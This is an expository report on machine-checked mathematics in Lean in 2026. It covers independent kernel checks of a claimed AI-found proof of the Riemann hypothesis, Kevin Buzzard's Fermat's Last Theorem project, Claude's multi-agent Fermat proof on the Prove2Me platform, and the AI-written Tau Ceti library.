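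Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, reduces the risk from the compiler and the runtime. Breitner produced the translation with AI and used the tool Aeneas to prove that it follows the same checking procedure. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to occur in Rust's compiler too, so checking a proof with both programs gives good protection against such bugs.

The assumption about set theory cannot be avoided entirely, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean cannot prove its own consistency. Benjamin Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, remains consistent after one adds infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach by applying the usual operations to smaller sets. Many mathematicians are comfortable with this assumption, but it goes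 beyond ZFC.

*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino, with Lorenzo Bresolin, 2026) makes the connection more precise. The two systems prove exactly the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, the language of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Any such sentence with a Lean proof therefore also has a proof from these set-theoretic axioms.

### Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

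On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of uncommented Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the four-page note that came with it, in which Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He chose not to publish a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which had passed 250,000 pages. Mathematicians could not check this proof by reading it, as they usually would.

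They did not need to settle how to state the theorem, because Mathlib already contained a definition that specialists in Lean and number theory had examined. An equivalent version is:

```lean
def RiemannClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ k : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) →
    riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The zeta function takes a complex number s and encodes information about the prime numbers. The definition is the statement that if the function is 0 at s, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes the well-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, as well as s = 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign it a value.

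Volunteers put this statement and four related theorems from Alpöge's code in a Challenge file that imported only Mathlib. The related theorems include the corresponding claim for Dirichlet L-functions, which encode information about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

Andrew Sutherland at MIT published the results as they came in. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these times for the first day:

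| Check on 20 November | Finished (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | 16:43 | No errors |
| Replay every file with leanchecker | about 18:17 | Accepted |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | 19:05 | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | 21:19 | Accepted after just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Run lean4lean on every file | about 21:55 | Accepted |

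The axiom check showed that the five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte. Any tampering with Mathlib's definition of the zeta function would have shown up in this comparison. Comparator and a similar feature in con-leche then confirmed that the five theorems matched the Challenge file.

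Some checkers stopped before they had checked the whole proof, without finding an error in it. Lean4lean reached its step limit in five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 stopped because they did not support one type that the proof used, though a newer version of con-leche did. A project that runs several checkers has to distinguish between a checker that stops at an unsupported type and one that rejects the proof.

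Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so the same family of AI models helped both write and test the proof. Nobody had to rely on those checks, however, because dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Maier reports that volunteers also repeated the build in a sandbox without network access, which closed a gap in the first day's checks. That build produced the same export, so there was no sign that the code had tampered with the original machine.

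On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. It goes through four criteria from Buzzard's post: the formal statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Several kernels had accepted the exported proof. Because the export contains none of the author's programs, malicious code in the source files could not have affected the kernels.

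The slowest checks were still running when the statement appeared. Lean's official kernel had accepted every file separately through leanchecker, but it uses only one thread, and on the morning of 22 November it had not finished checking the whole export. Comparator's own kernel checks were also unfinished, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for them. But a full comparator run had already accepted Robin's inequality, which concerns sums of divisors and is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers had derived it from Alpöge's proof.

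The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes, which supports Paulson's complaint about the size of proof objects, but anyone whose computer has around 100 gigabytes of memory can download it and repeat the check without compiling Alpöge's code. De Moura writes that the current method for external kernels does not scale to a project he mentions of more than 50 million lines, or to proposed libraries of over a billion. The Lean FRO is working on a more compact export format and on a way for external checkers to recheck only what has changed.

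## Running a project for years: the Fermat's Last Theorem project at Imperial College

When Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London began, Lean had no definitions for many of the objects in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Volunteers could not simply pick lemmas from a list, as they could in the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) project, because nobody can state a lemma in Lean before its objects are defined. Buzzard and his collaborators had to write the definitions, explain the proof to contributors and keep their early code working for years.

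### The theorem and the promise

Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor proved the theorem in the 1990s. Their two papers total about 150 pages but rely on many other papers. Buzzard estimated the length of the full proof at 2,000 to 3,000 pages in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, a talk in Exeter in April 2026.

The proof assumes that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers and derives a contradiction. Every n ≥ 3 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and mathematicians settled exponents 3 and 4 centuries ago, so it is enough to rule out prime exponents p ≥ 5. A solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ gives rise to the Frey curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), which is an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added. The points that give zero when p copies are added together form a two-dimensional space with p² elements, and symmetries of the algebraic numbers permute these points. A theorem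 that Barry Mazur proved in the 1970s implies, after some work, that the symmetries do not all preserve any one line through zero in this space, which contradicts the work of Wiles and Taylor, which implies that they do preserve such a line.

Buzzard plans to prove the second half of this argument and assume Mazur's theorem. He wrote his grant proposal in 2023, when a typical formalization covered at most a few hundred pages of mathematics, so he promised only to reduce Fermat's theorem to results known in the 1980s. In outline, the target is an implication:

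```lean
theorem fermat_from_older_results
    (mazur : MazurTheorem) (others : OtherOlderTheorems) : FermatClaim := by
  sorry
```

`MazurTheorem` and `OtherOlderTheorems` stand for the full Lean statements of the older results. If someone replaces the `sorry` with a proof, Lean can confirm that these results imply Fermat's theorem even though nobody in the project has formalized their proofs. The assumptions need as much human review as the final theorem, because if a mistake made one of them false, anything would follow from it and the implication would not support Fermat's theorem.

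The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public body, funds the project. Buzzard gives the amount as £1 million over five years in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), while Asher's *Formalize everything, now!* (2026) puts it at about £934,000. When Buzzard (2023) announced the award, he did not know whether the whole proof could be formalized in five years and expected a lot to depend on who joined. The grant runs from October 2024 to September 2029, according to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the project's description of its code. Taylor planned the route of the proof in discussions with Buzzard. It is a modern variant of the original proof and uses ideas from Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger.

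Buzzard also promised the EPSRC that he would add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and create a document in which people could explore the modern proof. Hardly anyone doubted the theorem. He wanted to test Lean, formalize the mathematics of the Langlands program in it (a large set of conjectures that connect number theory with other fields), make the proof interactive and, less seriously, check that everything in the proof was right. In the abstract of *Formalizing Fermat* (2025), he reported that by May 2025 the work had found gaps in some older mathematics, but a year later he had found nothing wrong with the proof of Fermat's theorem itself.

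### Opening the work to outsiders

Buzzard wrote his blueprint one part of the proof at a time as the project went along, whereas the PFR volunteers had a nearly complete blueprint within days. In May 2024, in a forum discussion with Carneiro and Commelin, he described a part with 12 results that were already stated in Lean and proved in the blueprint, and needed only Lean proofs.

At first, the project posted numbered lists of outstanding tasks on Zulip, as Tao had done for PFR. In October 2024 Pietro Monticone, a maintainer of the Equational Theories Project, brought that project's task board to the Fermat project. The contribution guide in *Project Dashboard* (2024) sets out the same steps, from claiming a task to review and merging, and limits each person to one task at a time.

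Getting the board running took almost three weeks, mostly because Imperial College, which owns the GitHub account, was slow to grant permissions. In January 2025 Buzzard claimed a task himself, but the board didn't update because the access token behind the scripts had expired. He had ignored GitHub's email about it. Faults like this are easy to fix, but a project that runs for five years will have many of them and needs someone around to notice them.

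A blueprint written during the project can also contain work the organiser has since dropped. In February 2025 Django Peeters finished a lemma from the blueprint but could not find it among the tasks. The lemma belonged to an experiment with a new definition of the finite adeles, which combine information about a number system at every prime. The definition uses a ring called Ẑ, in which each element gives a consistent set of remainders modulo every positive whole number. Peeters's lemma concerned the rational numbers that lie in Ẑ and have an inverse there. These are only 1 and −1, because every rational number in Ẑ is a whole number, so the inverse must be one too.

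Buzzard had never made tasks for this experiment, but he welcomed the proof. He had recently shown on paper that the new definition agreed with the textbook definition, and he found the new one much more pleasant to work with. When Monticone announced three days later that the pull request was ready to merge, Buzzard replied that he would review it first.

About 30 people wrote code for the project at first, and Buzzard knew all of them. By early 2026 the project had accepted code from just over 60, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*. Many others, including anonymous number theorists, sent ideas or tried to join. After a week away at a music festival in August 2025, Buzzard had 7,000 unread messages about the proof.

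### Why more volunteers did not make it much faster

People often asked Buzzard which tactics or AI tools would speed the project up. In May 2025, in *accelerating FLT (with tactics or AI)*, he wrote that he had no good answer to either question. He had learned in the first six months that he needed to write more of the blueprint, state more lemmas with `sorry` and set more tasks, which was an efficient way to involve other people. His main problem was finding the time; he had lectured in both Cambridge and Oxford the week before.

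Before a volunteer can prove a lemma, somebody has to choose a route through the proof, write the definitions in Lean and cut the argument into pieces that make sense on their own. Few people know enough number theory and enough Lean to do this. The modern route is also hard to extract from the published literature, which makes planning harder. Buzzard reported that by December 2025 most of the gaps were big theorems, and small lemmas mostly did not exist yet. When he broke a big theorem into others, he or somebody else usually proved the small connecting lemmas quickly.

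The two earlier projects needed far less preparation:

| Project | Definitions it had to supply | Contributors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFR | Entropy and quantities built from it | 25 to 30 | About three weeks for the first theorem |
| Equational Theories | Magmas, laws and implication | More than 50 | Under seven months |
| Fermat | Adeles, automorphic forms, Hilbert modular forms and many others | Just over 60 with accepted code | Five years of funding |

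A newcomer to the Equational Theories Project could learn what a magma is in a minute, and contributors opened 450 pull requests in the first three weeks. The PFR project had its definition of entropy within two days.

The Fermat project spent most of 2025 on a single space of automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Buzzard worked with Salvatore Mercuri, Matthew Jasper, Maddy Crim, William Coram, Yaël Dillies and others to define the space and prove that it is finite-dimensional, meaning that all of its functions can be built by scaling and adding a finite set of them. *A bottom-up approach to formalisation in the FLT project* (Mercuri, January 2026) presented a proof without any `sorry`. Mathematicians had known this result since the 1960s, so the promised reduction could have assumed it. Buzzard wanted it formalized anyway because the work would bring some of the main objects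 in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Mathlib.

Science News reports that the effort this took made Buzzard doubt he would finish in five years. But in his April talk, he was still confident that by 2029 the project would reduce the proof to results known in the 1980s.

In early 2026 he turned to the other end of the proof, giving a course of 11 lectures that reduced Fermat's Last Theorem to older results plus one modularity lifting theorem, the kind of result at the centre of Wiles's argument. He planned to explain that theorem's proof in three more lectures, after which he or his PhD student Andrew Yang would start formalizing it. He also planned a new blueprint that would begin with Fermat's theorem and work down to the assumptions.

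This would produce more tasks, but fewer people could do them. Buzzard expected contributors to need at least the knowledge of a PhD student in number theory. Training can enlarge that group a little. The Lean community's *Formalizing Class Field Theory* describes a July 2025 summer school in Oxford where he and Richard Hill lectured on class field theory, another part of number theory. Number theorists and Lean users attended lectures in the morning and worked on formalization together in the afternoon.

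### Offers of help from AI

The 2024 contribution guide has no rule about AI. By May of that year, a language model had written one of the project's proofs, and Buzzard recalled that the proof was right the first time. In practice, Buzzard and the other reviewers decided what to accept.

In the May 2025 discussion, Shreyas Srinivas warned that AI-written proofs would be hard to maintain even if people reviewed everything. Jason Rute replied that with the right checks the project could trust such proofs as much as human ones, but that their usefulness was a separate question. Dillies thought the turning point would come when a model could write all the basic lemmas about a new definition with few errors and respond to a reviewer's comments, such as a request to use an existing definition.

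In December 2025 Buzzard wrote that a clumsy AI proof ten times longer than necessary would be a step backwards, because he would have to maintain it for years. New versions of Lean and Mathlib can break old code, so every extra line may need repair later. He also expected AI models to struggle with definitions he had only just written. He repeatedly told people who offered to help using AI that the small lemmas were under control and that they should formalize one of the big assumptions nobody was working on. He suggested Mazur's theorem, which would mean formalizing a paper of more than 100 pages and all its references.

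Outsiders could try something else without his permission, since anyone can copy an open repository and work on the copy. In PolyProof's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, AI agents work together to replace the `sorry` placeholders in such a copy. PolyProof accepts a proof if it compiles without depending on `sorryAx`. This test is too weak for untrusted authors, because it would miss a new axiom or a changed definition. An axiom check for this project also needs an exact list of the older theorems that a proof may assume. Even with a perfect test, the maintainers at Imperial would still have to decide whether they wanted to maintain the result.

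By February 2026 Buzzard was considering a compromise in which the Fermat project could use AI-written code that was poor by Mathlib's standards. In *sloplib* (2026), he suggested that AI tools could probably already develop well-documented theories that he needed, such as that of the Tate curve, a part of the theory of elliptic curves. To answer the objection about maintenance, somebody, perhaps the AI itself, would also have to keep the code working.

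He also tested a model by asking it to define Hilbert modular forms, a type of automorphic form he needs for his proof. The first attempt was wrong, the second less wrong and the third nearly right. By then he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself.

In the April talk, Buzzard joked that he could take the grant money on a cruise around the world, then come back in 2028 and have AI formalize all of Fermat's theorem in a week. Meta had recently formalized a 700-page textbook in a week for about $100,000. He did not yet believe AI could do the same for Fermat's theorem, because the successes so far had involved definitions that were already in Mathlib or easy to write. A full proof needed difficult ones, such as Shimura varieties, a family of geometric spaces. He challenged AI developers to formalize Mazur's theorem and to define certain spaces whose points correspond to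 abelian varieties, the higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. He could not see a path to a complete proof by 2029.

Buzzard then scheduled a workshop on the project in London for 6–10 July 2026. Logos Research, the technology company that funded it, had proposed an experiment in which AI would formalize the prerequisites and perhaps some of the main ideas. Seven months earlier, Buzzard had written that his team needed no help from AI.

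### What is left to do after September 2026

On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Buzzard had doubted that AI could do this, mainly because of the missing definitions, but they did not stop Claude.

A definition in Mathlib has to be the right one and convenient to work with, because other people will build on it. Definitions matter less in a proof that nobody intends to reuse.

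Buzzard wrote in Xena the same day that his project still had work to do. Claude had achieved some of the project's aims and gone well beyond the promised reduction of the theorem to results known in the 1980s. But Buzzard was still preparing pull requests to add number theory to Mathlib, and he owed the EPSRC the document for exploring the modern proof. He thought Anthropic was unlikely to write one, and Claude had followed an account of the original proof from 1995.

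The additions to Mathlib depend on other people having time to review them. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Mathlib had around 3,000 open pull requests that month, with more than 600 active in the review queue. In their October post, Avigad, Buzzard and five other mathematicians supported a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warned that doing it badly could cause lasting damage.

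Buzzard wants a blueprint in which readers can expand any step to see its proof and collapse it again. In April the blueprint software could not do this and drew the first two chapters as unrelated charts. He hoped to have a clear blueprint of the whole reduction by the end of 2026, with much of the formalization still to be done.

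## Letting AI agents write everything: Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Tau Ceti library

In the Imperial project, people plan the proof, write the key definitions and review every change. Two much larger efforts in 2026 left most of this to AI agents. One was Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published on 4 September. The other is Tau Ceti, a library launched in July, which has to supply definitions and theorems for other people to build on rather than prove a single theorem.

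### Eleven days in August

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for AI formalization, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents worked on it together, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They produced about six billion tokens (words or parts of words). That is more than 450 tokens for each of the 13 million lines in the final code, so most of the output must have gone into planning, reviewing and failed attempts.

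According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the run began in the early hours of 7 August and reached a proof of the theorem at 10 p.m. on 17 August. The only Lean people wrote was the one-line goal. They occasionally encouraged the agents or commented on priorities, as when Peng asked the agents to "push" Mazur's theorem "to be done soon". The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. The proof files also contain about 533,000 smaller helper lemmas.

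The agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of the original proof, and built on Mathlib, the Imperial project and flt-regular, an earlier Lean proof of Fermat's theorem for exponents that are regular primes. The opening reduction follows the Imperial blueprint, and 106 files are adapted, with credit, from the Imperial project and flt-regular. Buzzard explains on Xena that Claude's new argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards. flt-regular covers the smaller odd primes, since all odd primes below 37 are regular.

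### Why the first attempts failed

Claude had already failed several times. In those runs the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia lab whose members helped build the Prove2Me platform, says the agents also duplicated work. Only about 7% of the final code, excluding generated boilerplate, came from these attempts.

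The PFR volunteers had divided their work by replacing `sorry` placeholders in a shared set of files. Chen and colleagues, who developed Prove2Me, argue that this does not scale to many agents. When someone changes a file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Agents editing the same files also interfere with one another, and somebody has to merge their changes in order. A few dozen volunteers can tolerate these delays, but agents work around the clock and produce changes much faster.

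### One card for each theorem

The successful run used Prove2Me, which keeps statements and proofs in separate files. Its unit of work is a card with a single theorem statement and a description in ordinary language. Here is a simplified example:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem two_dvd_of_sq (n : ℕ) (h : 2 ∣ n ^ 2) : 2 ∣ n := by
  sorry
```

The theorem is that if 2 divides n², then 2 divides n. Nobody has proved it yet, but another agent can already use it to prove that 4 divides n²:

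```lean
import Theorems.Thm_two_dvd_of_sq

theorem solution (n : ℕ) (h : 2 ∣ n ^ 2) : 4 ∣ n ^ 2 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := two_dvd_of_sq n h
  exact ⟨k ^ 2, by rw [hk]; ring⟩
```

Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch because it depends on a card that may still be open. Once somebody proves the first card, the platform automatically marks the second as proved. The agent working on the first card never has to download or compile the second. Nobody can edit a published statement, so a later change cannot break the connection between the two cards.

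For Fermat's theorem, these connections formed a tree with the goal at the top and open cards at the edge. The tree recorded the project's state independently of any one agent's memory. Agents could also search the descriptions for existing results before posting a new card.

### Why a false lemma cannot spoil the theorem

Suppose an agent posts a card claiming that if 2 divides n², then 4 divides n. This is false for n = 2, and another agent can submit a disproof:

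```lean
theorem solution : ¬ (∀ n : ℕ, 2 ∣ n ^ 2 → 4 ∣ n) :=
  fun h => absurd (h 2 (by norm_num)) (by norm_num)
```

Nobody can prove the false card, so any proof-sketch that uses it stays unfinished. The agents have to correct the statement or find a route that avoids it, which takes time, but the mistake cannot make the goal count as proved.

This reasoning assumes that the cards do not depend on one another in a circle. If the proof of card A uses card B and the proof of B uses A, neither card has been proved. Anyone who checks the finished tree has to rule out such loops and confirm that each proof matches its card.

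### Choosing tasks and judging their difficulty

The agents used the tree to decide what to prove next. They also kept a shared plan with estimates of how long hard steps might take. On 10 August, one agent estimated "days" for a lemma about elliptic curves. A second agent noticed that the lemma's proof needed Ribet's level-lowering theorem, one of the deepest ingredients of the project, for which the plan's estimate was months.

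Other estimates were far too pessimistic. On the morning of 11 August, the plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but the agents finished it that evening. Five days later, an agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to prove another step that had been expected to take weeks. It found that most of the difficult mathematics was already in one of its earlier proofs.

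The count passed 10,000 theorems on the sixth day, but Ribet's theorem and the central modularity lifting step stayed open until the last minute. The agents had already written the sketches connecting these two results to the goal, so when they proved the last open card, the rest of the tree closed within seconds.

### Agents reviewing other agents

Before work began on a card, other agents usually checked that its statement was true. At about 10:10 a.m. on 15 August, a reviewer found a false statement. The agents corrected it and had proved everything in that branch by 12:54.

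Reviewers also missed errors. On the last day, agents found two false lemmas that had passed review. For one of them, the reviewer had argued that a case worked but had not computed it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample.

The other mistake was the reviewer's assumption that two maps must be equal if multiplying each by a number r gives the same result. This can fail, as it does on a clock, where doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock. In the lemma, cancelling r would have been safe for maps that respect addition, but the statement did not require this. Another agent objected, and the reviewer found its own mistake about an hour and a half before the proof was complete.

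These examples show that agents running on the same model can catch one another's errors. It is unclear how often reviewers missed errors, because Claude chose most of the published excerpts and a false lemma that nobody used could have gone unnoticed. The reviews saved the agents from trying to prove false statements, but the theorem's correctness did not depend on the reviews because Lean checked the proofs.

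### Checking the complete proof

When the platform marked the goal as proved, one agent told the team to say only that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The platform had compiled each proof separately and taken the statements of the other cards on trust.

The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform. A day later it built them as one Lean project, with a test that would fail if the goal depended on `sorry` or an extra axiom. The project also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's theorem from the goal. Comparator then accepted the released files, as did a version of nanoda with small published changes to make it faster.

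Anthropic also asked Buzzard to examine the code. He recalls on Xena that his own machine quickly ran out of memory, and that he told the company he could not vouch for anything until he saw the code compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. The code compiled there, taking nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib does, and comparator accepted it.

Buzzard concluded that AI can now formalize thousands of pages of existing mathematics in days. He expects this to make refereeing easier and to expose incomplete arguments in the literature. In a comment for Anthropic, he added that AI-written formal proofs are now robust enough to build on, since the later layers of this proof rest on many earlier ones.

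He also wrote that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new about the theorem from the proof. He had already been 99.9% sure of the theorem. As far as he could tell, Claude had faithfully followed the early literature.

### A correct proof that is hard to reuse

Six weeks later, Avigad, Buzzard and five other formalizers took a less favourable view of the code, writing that it "probably has little ongoing value". Their view is compatible with the earlier judgement. The agents could build on one another's cards because they needed only special cases that led to one goal, but mathematicians with other goals need general definitions and theorems.

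A wrong definition inside the proof cannot change what the goal means. But if an agent defines a modular elliptic curve incorrectly, Lean will still accept correct proofs about the wrong kind of curve, and those proofs may even help to reach the goal. Anyone who reuses the definition in another project will copy the mistake too.

A correct definition can also be awkward to use. Claude's code defines modularity for a particular equation, although an elliptic curve has many equations. Replacing x with x + 1, for example, gives a different equation for the same curve. Someone starting from another equation would need to prove that modularity carries over. The code also proves the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and Wiles only in the cases needed for Fermat's theorem, and its documentation includes a warning not to cite them as the general results.

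About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what would keep the code out of Mathlib. Claude listed these problems, among others:

- About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.
- The published files contain no comments. The agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, so the team removed them before release.
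- More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, compared with two in Mathlib itself.
- An update from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching Mathlib, changed 26% of the 29,511 proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs.

The duplication comes partly from the method that made the run possible. Each card had its own proof, so an agent that needed a helper lemma from another card's proof often wrote it again. Keeping the proofs separate let many agents work at once but left the same material scattered across thousands of files.

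Cleaning up AI-written code can take longer than replacing it. In February 2026 the AI company Math, Inc. formalized results on sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal spheres together as densely as possible, while a human-led team was already working on them. Avigad and colleagues report that the team tried to clean up the company's code but then discarded it, though it still used AI for its own version. Claude similarly suggested that people could consult the Fermat code while writing new developments for Mathlib.

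### Prove2Me as an open platform

Each public mission on Prove2Me has a human captain, who chooses a goal, the definitions it needs and a series of milestone lemmas. The captain's agent can write all the Lean, but the captain must confirm each statement individually, and a moderator reviews the mission before it opens. Agents may then add any number of intermediate lemmas without human review.

Captains don't have to know Lean, because a separate agent translates the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, without seeing its source, so that the captain can compare the translation with the original. This makes it easier to take part, but a mistake in the translation could hide a mistake in the Lean code. Milestones also keep different agents from formalizing the same lemma in incompatible ways.

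The early missions were much cheaper than previous work on this scale. In one, six agents formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms, which are methods for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. They wrote 151,000 lines in 13 days on subscriptions worth about $400. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta's earlier formalization of a combinatorics textbook used 30,000 agents and cost about $100,000 for 130,000 lines. They caution that the cost of flat-rate subscriptions can't be compared directly with that of metered use, and that the missions had newer models, so the saving does not measure the platform's effect.

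In another small experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked together entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days. DAPLab counts 186 missions on the platform, in subjects from number theory to topology.

### Tau Ceti: people write the plans, AI writes the code

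Prove2Me accepts a mission even if its subject is far from anything in existing libraries, whereas Tau Ceti extends Mathlib one area at a time. Tau Ceti's organisers want to formalize roughly the mathematics that graduate students in each field would know, and leave recent research to other projects.

People write the library's roadmaps, which are plans for what each area should contain, and other people review them. AI agents write, review and maintain the code. A person who finds a mistake in the code can report it but should leave the repair to an agent. The project's description, Tau Ceti, calls the library an experiment in which "everything is written by AIs".

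Tau Ceti needs more human direction than the Fermat run because a library has no single result to aim for. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* that every definition and theorem in a library is a product in its own right, so each one has to match the mathematics it is meant to express. Someone who wants to trust Claude's Fermat proof only has to check one short statement against the theorem, whereas a wrong definition in Tau Ceti can affect every project that uses it.

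The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative back the library and share a major donor, Alex Gerko, who founded the trading company XTX Markets. In 2025, a year before Tau Ceti's launch, Gerko gave $5 million to each, according to Lean's timeline. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive 10m from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko* describes the purpose as developing Lean and Mathlib. Tau Ceti itself has hardly any budget for checks and reviews, and contributors pay for the AI that writes their code.

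### From a roadmap to merged code

Most contributors run a program called a worker on their own computers. Each round completes one piece of work, which takes roughly this course:

1. The worker looks for maintenance and reviews that need doing. If it finds none, it picks an item from a roadmap that nobody else has claimed.
2. An agent writes the code and opens a pull request. It may add at most 3,000 lines, and no new file may exceed 1,250 lines.
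3. CI checks the changed files, including their documentation and style.
4. AI reviewers approve the change, ask for revisions or block it.
5. The contributor's agent makes revisions or disputes the objections.
6. A final set of tests builds the code and checks its axioms before the change can enter the library.

People write the rubrics for the AI reviewers, which cover correctness, generality, naming and reuse of existing code, among other things. The rubrics are adversarial and require reviewers to search for wrong formalizations, vacuously true statements, and cases where the author has only moved a difficulty elsewhere. The organisers are also developing a way for human and AI judges to compare reviews, and Tau Ceti keeps a public archive of past reviews.

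The reviews were meant to start automatically, but the organisers have switched this off, so people run them from the command line and can pay for them with their own AI subscriptions. Agents cannot change the scripts and rules through an ordinary contribution, because such changes need human approval.

The worker protects the contributor's computer less well. By default, its agents have unrestricted access to the machine, and the sandbox is optional. The organisers advise other projects to use only tagged versions of the library, because the latest code has not yet had a security audit.

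Students have priority over the library. If a student wants to be the first to formalize some known mathematics, Tau Ceti's organisers will try to leave it alone, and they say they will delete finished code if necessary. They make exceptions for claims as broad as "differential geometry". Other people can register their plans too, but the organisers do not stop work on foundational material for them.

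### Keeping the library up to date

Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions and its latest changes. Every hour a program looks for a recent version of Mathlib to move to. If the new version breaks something, agents repair it, and the update goes in only after the usual checks and reviews.

A looser arrangement would take much less work. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman quotes a proposal for a permissive AI library that would delete any files that stopped compiling after an update and hope that agents restored them. The blogger would rather replace the broken proofs with `sorry`, since deletions could regularly remove large parts of the library. Under either plan, other projects could suddenly lose theorems they depend on.

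### Size and early use

By November 2026, four months after its launch, Tau Ceti had 6.5 million lines and 366,101 definitions, theorems and other declarations. That is nearly three times as many lines as Mathlib, which people have been building since 2017. Clason and colleagues attribute the speed to AI reviewers.

Other people have already used the library. In late August, Reservoir's *TauCeti*, a page in Lean's package index, listed nine packages that depended on it, including a physics library and tools for computational algebra. At least two of the nine came from Lean's organisation, so the count is weak evidence of demand from independent users. *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, a list of well-known results, credits Tau Ceti's contributors with the Lean proof of Green's theorem, which relates an integral around a closed curve to an integral over the area inside it. Axiom's classification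 of the finite simple groups also takes its definitions from Tau Ceti.

### Is the code easy to build on?

Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, compared Mathlib with six other libraries, four of them written by AI. They left out projects aimed at a single theorem, such as Claude's Fermat proof. The table shows some of their results, with Meta's textbook library, Atlas, as a second AI-written example:

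| Measure | Mathlib | Tau Ceti | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate claims inside each theorem's proof, on average | 0.21 | 0.89 | 3.22 |
| Declarations that other files cannot use | 1.1% | 14.0% | 37.1% |
| Declarations that are instances | 10.7% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23% | 44% | 47% |

An intermediate claim inside a proof can't be used in other proofs, so anyone who needs the same fact must prove it again. An instance records, for example, that the integers form a ring, which lets Lean apply general theorems about rings to them automatically. Explicit arguments are details that the user must supply each time they apply a theorem. Tau Ceti is less convenient to build on than Mathlib by all four measures, though it is closer to Mathlib than Atlas is.

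Proof length may depend more on a project's purpose than on its author. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs, which people wrote and reviewed, also averages 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem. But the archive resembles Mathlib on the other three measures, so purpose does not explain those differences. Mathlib has also had years of reorganisation, unlike a new library. Asher and Pellegrino have not yet tested whether improving a library's code moves these numbers in the expected direction.

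Other figures are more encouraging. In Tau Ceti, 42% of declarations are used outside the file that defines them, compared with 29% in Mathlib, though this depends partly on how each library divides its code into files. Only about 1% of Tau Ceti's theorems duplicate another's statement, whereas Claude counted about 40% word-for-word repetition in the Fermat proof. The two counts use different methods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a shared library with reviews for reuse avoids much of the duplication.

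### What outside users found

Clason and colleagues work on inverse problems, where the goal is to recover an unknown cause from measurements, such as the inside of a body from a scan. They needed the Moore–Penrose inverse, which gives the best approximate solution of Tx = y when an exact one may not exist. If several solutions are equally good, it gives the smallest.

Tau Ceti's agents had added this inverse in October, largely by importing an existing formalization from the company Kitware. The definition is correct but covers only finite-dimensional spaces. It also defines the inverse for every y, whereas in the infinite-dimensional problems that interest the group, some measurements y have no best approximate solution. The group therefore had AI agents write a more general version for its own library, AutoIP.

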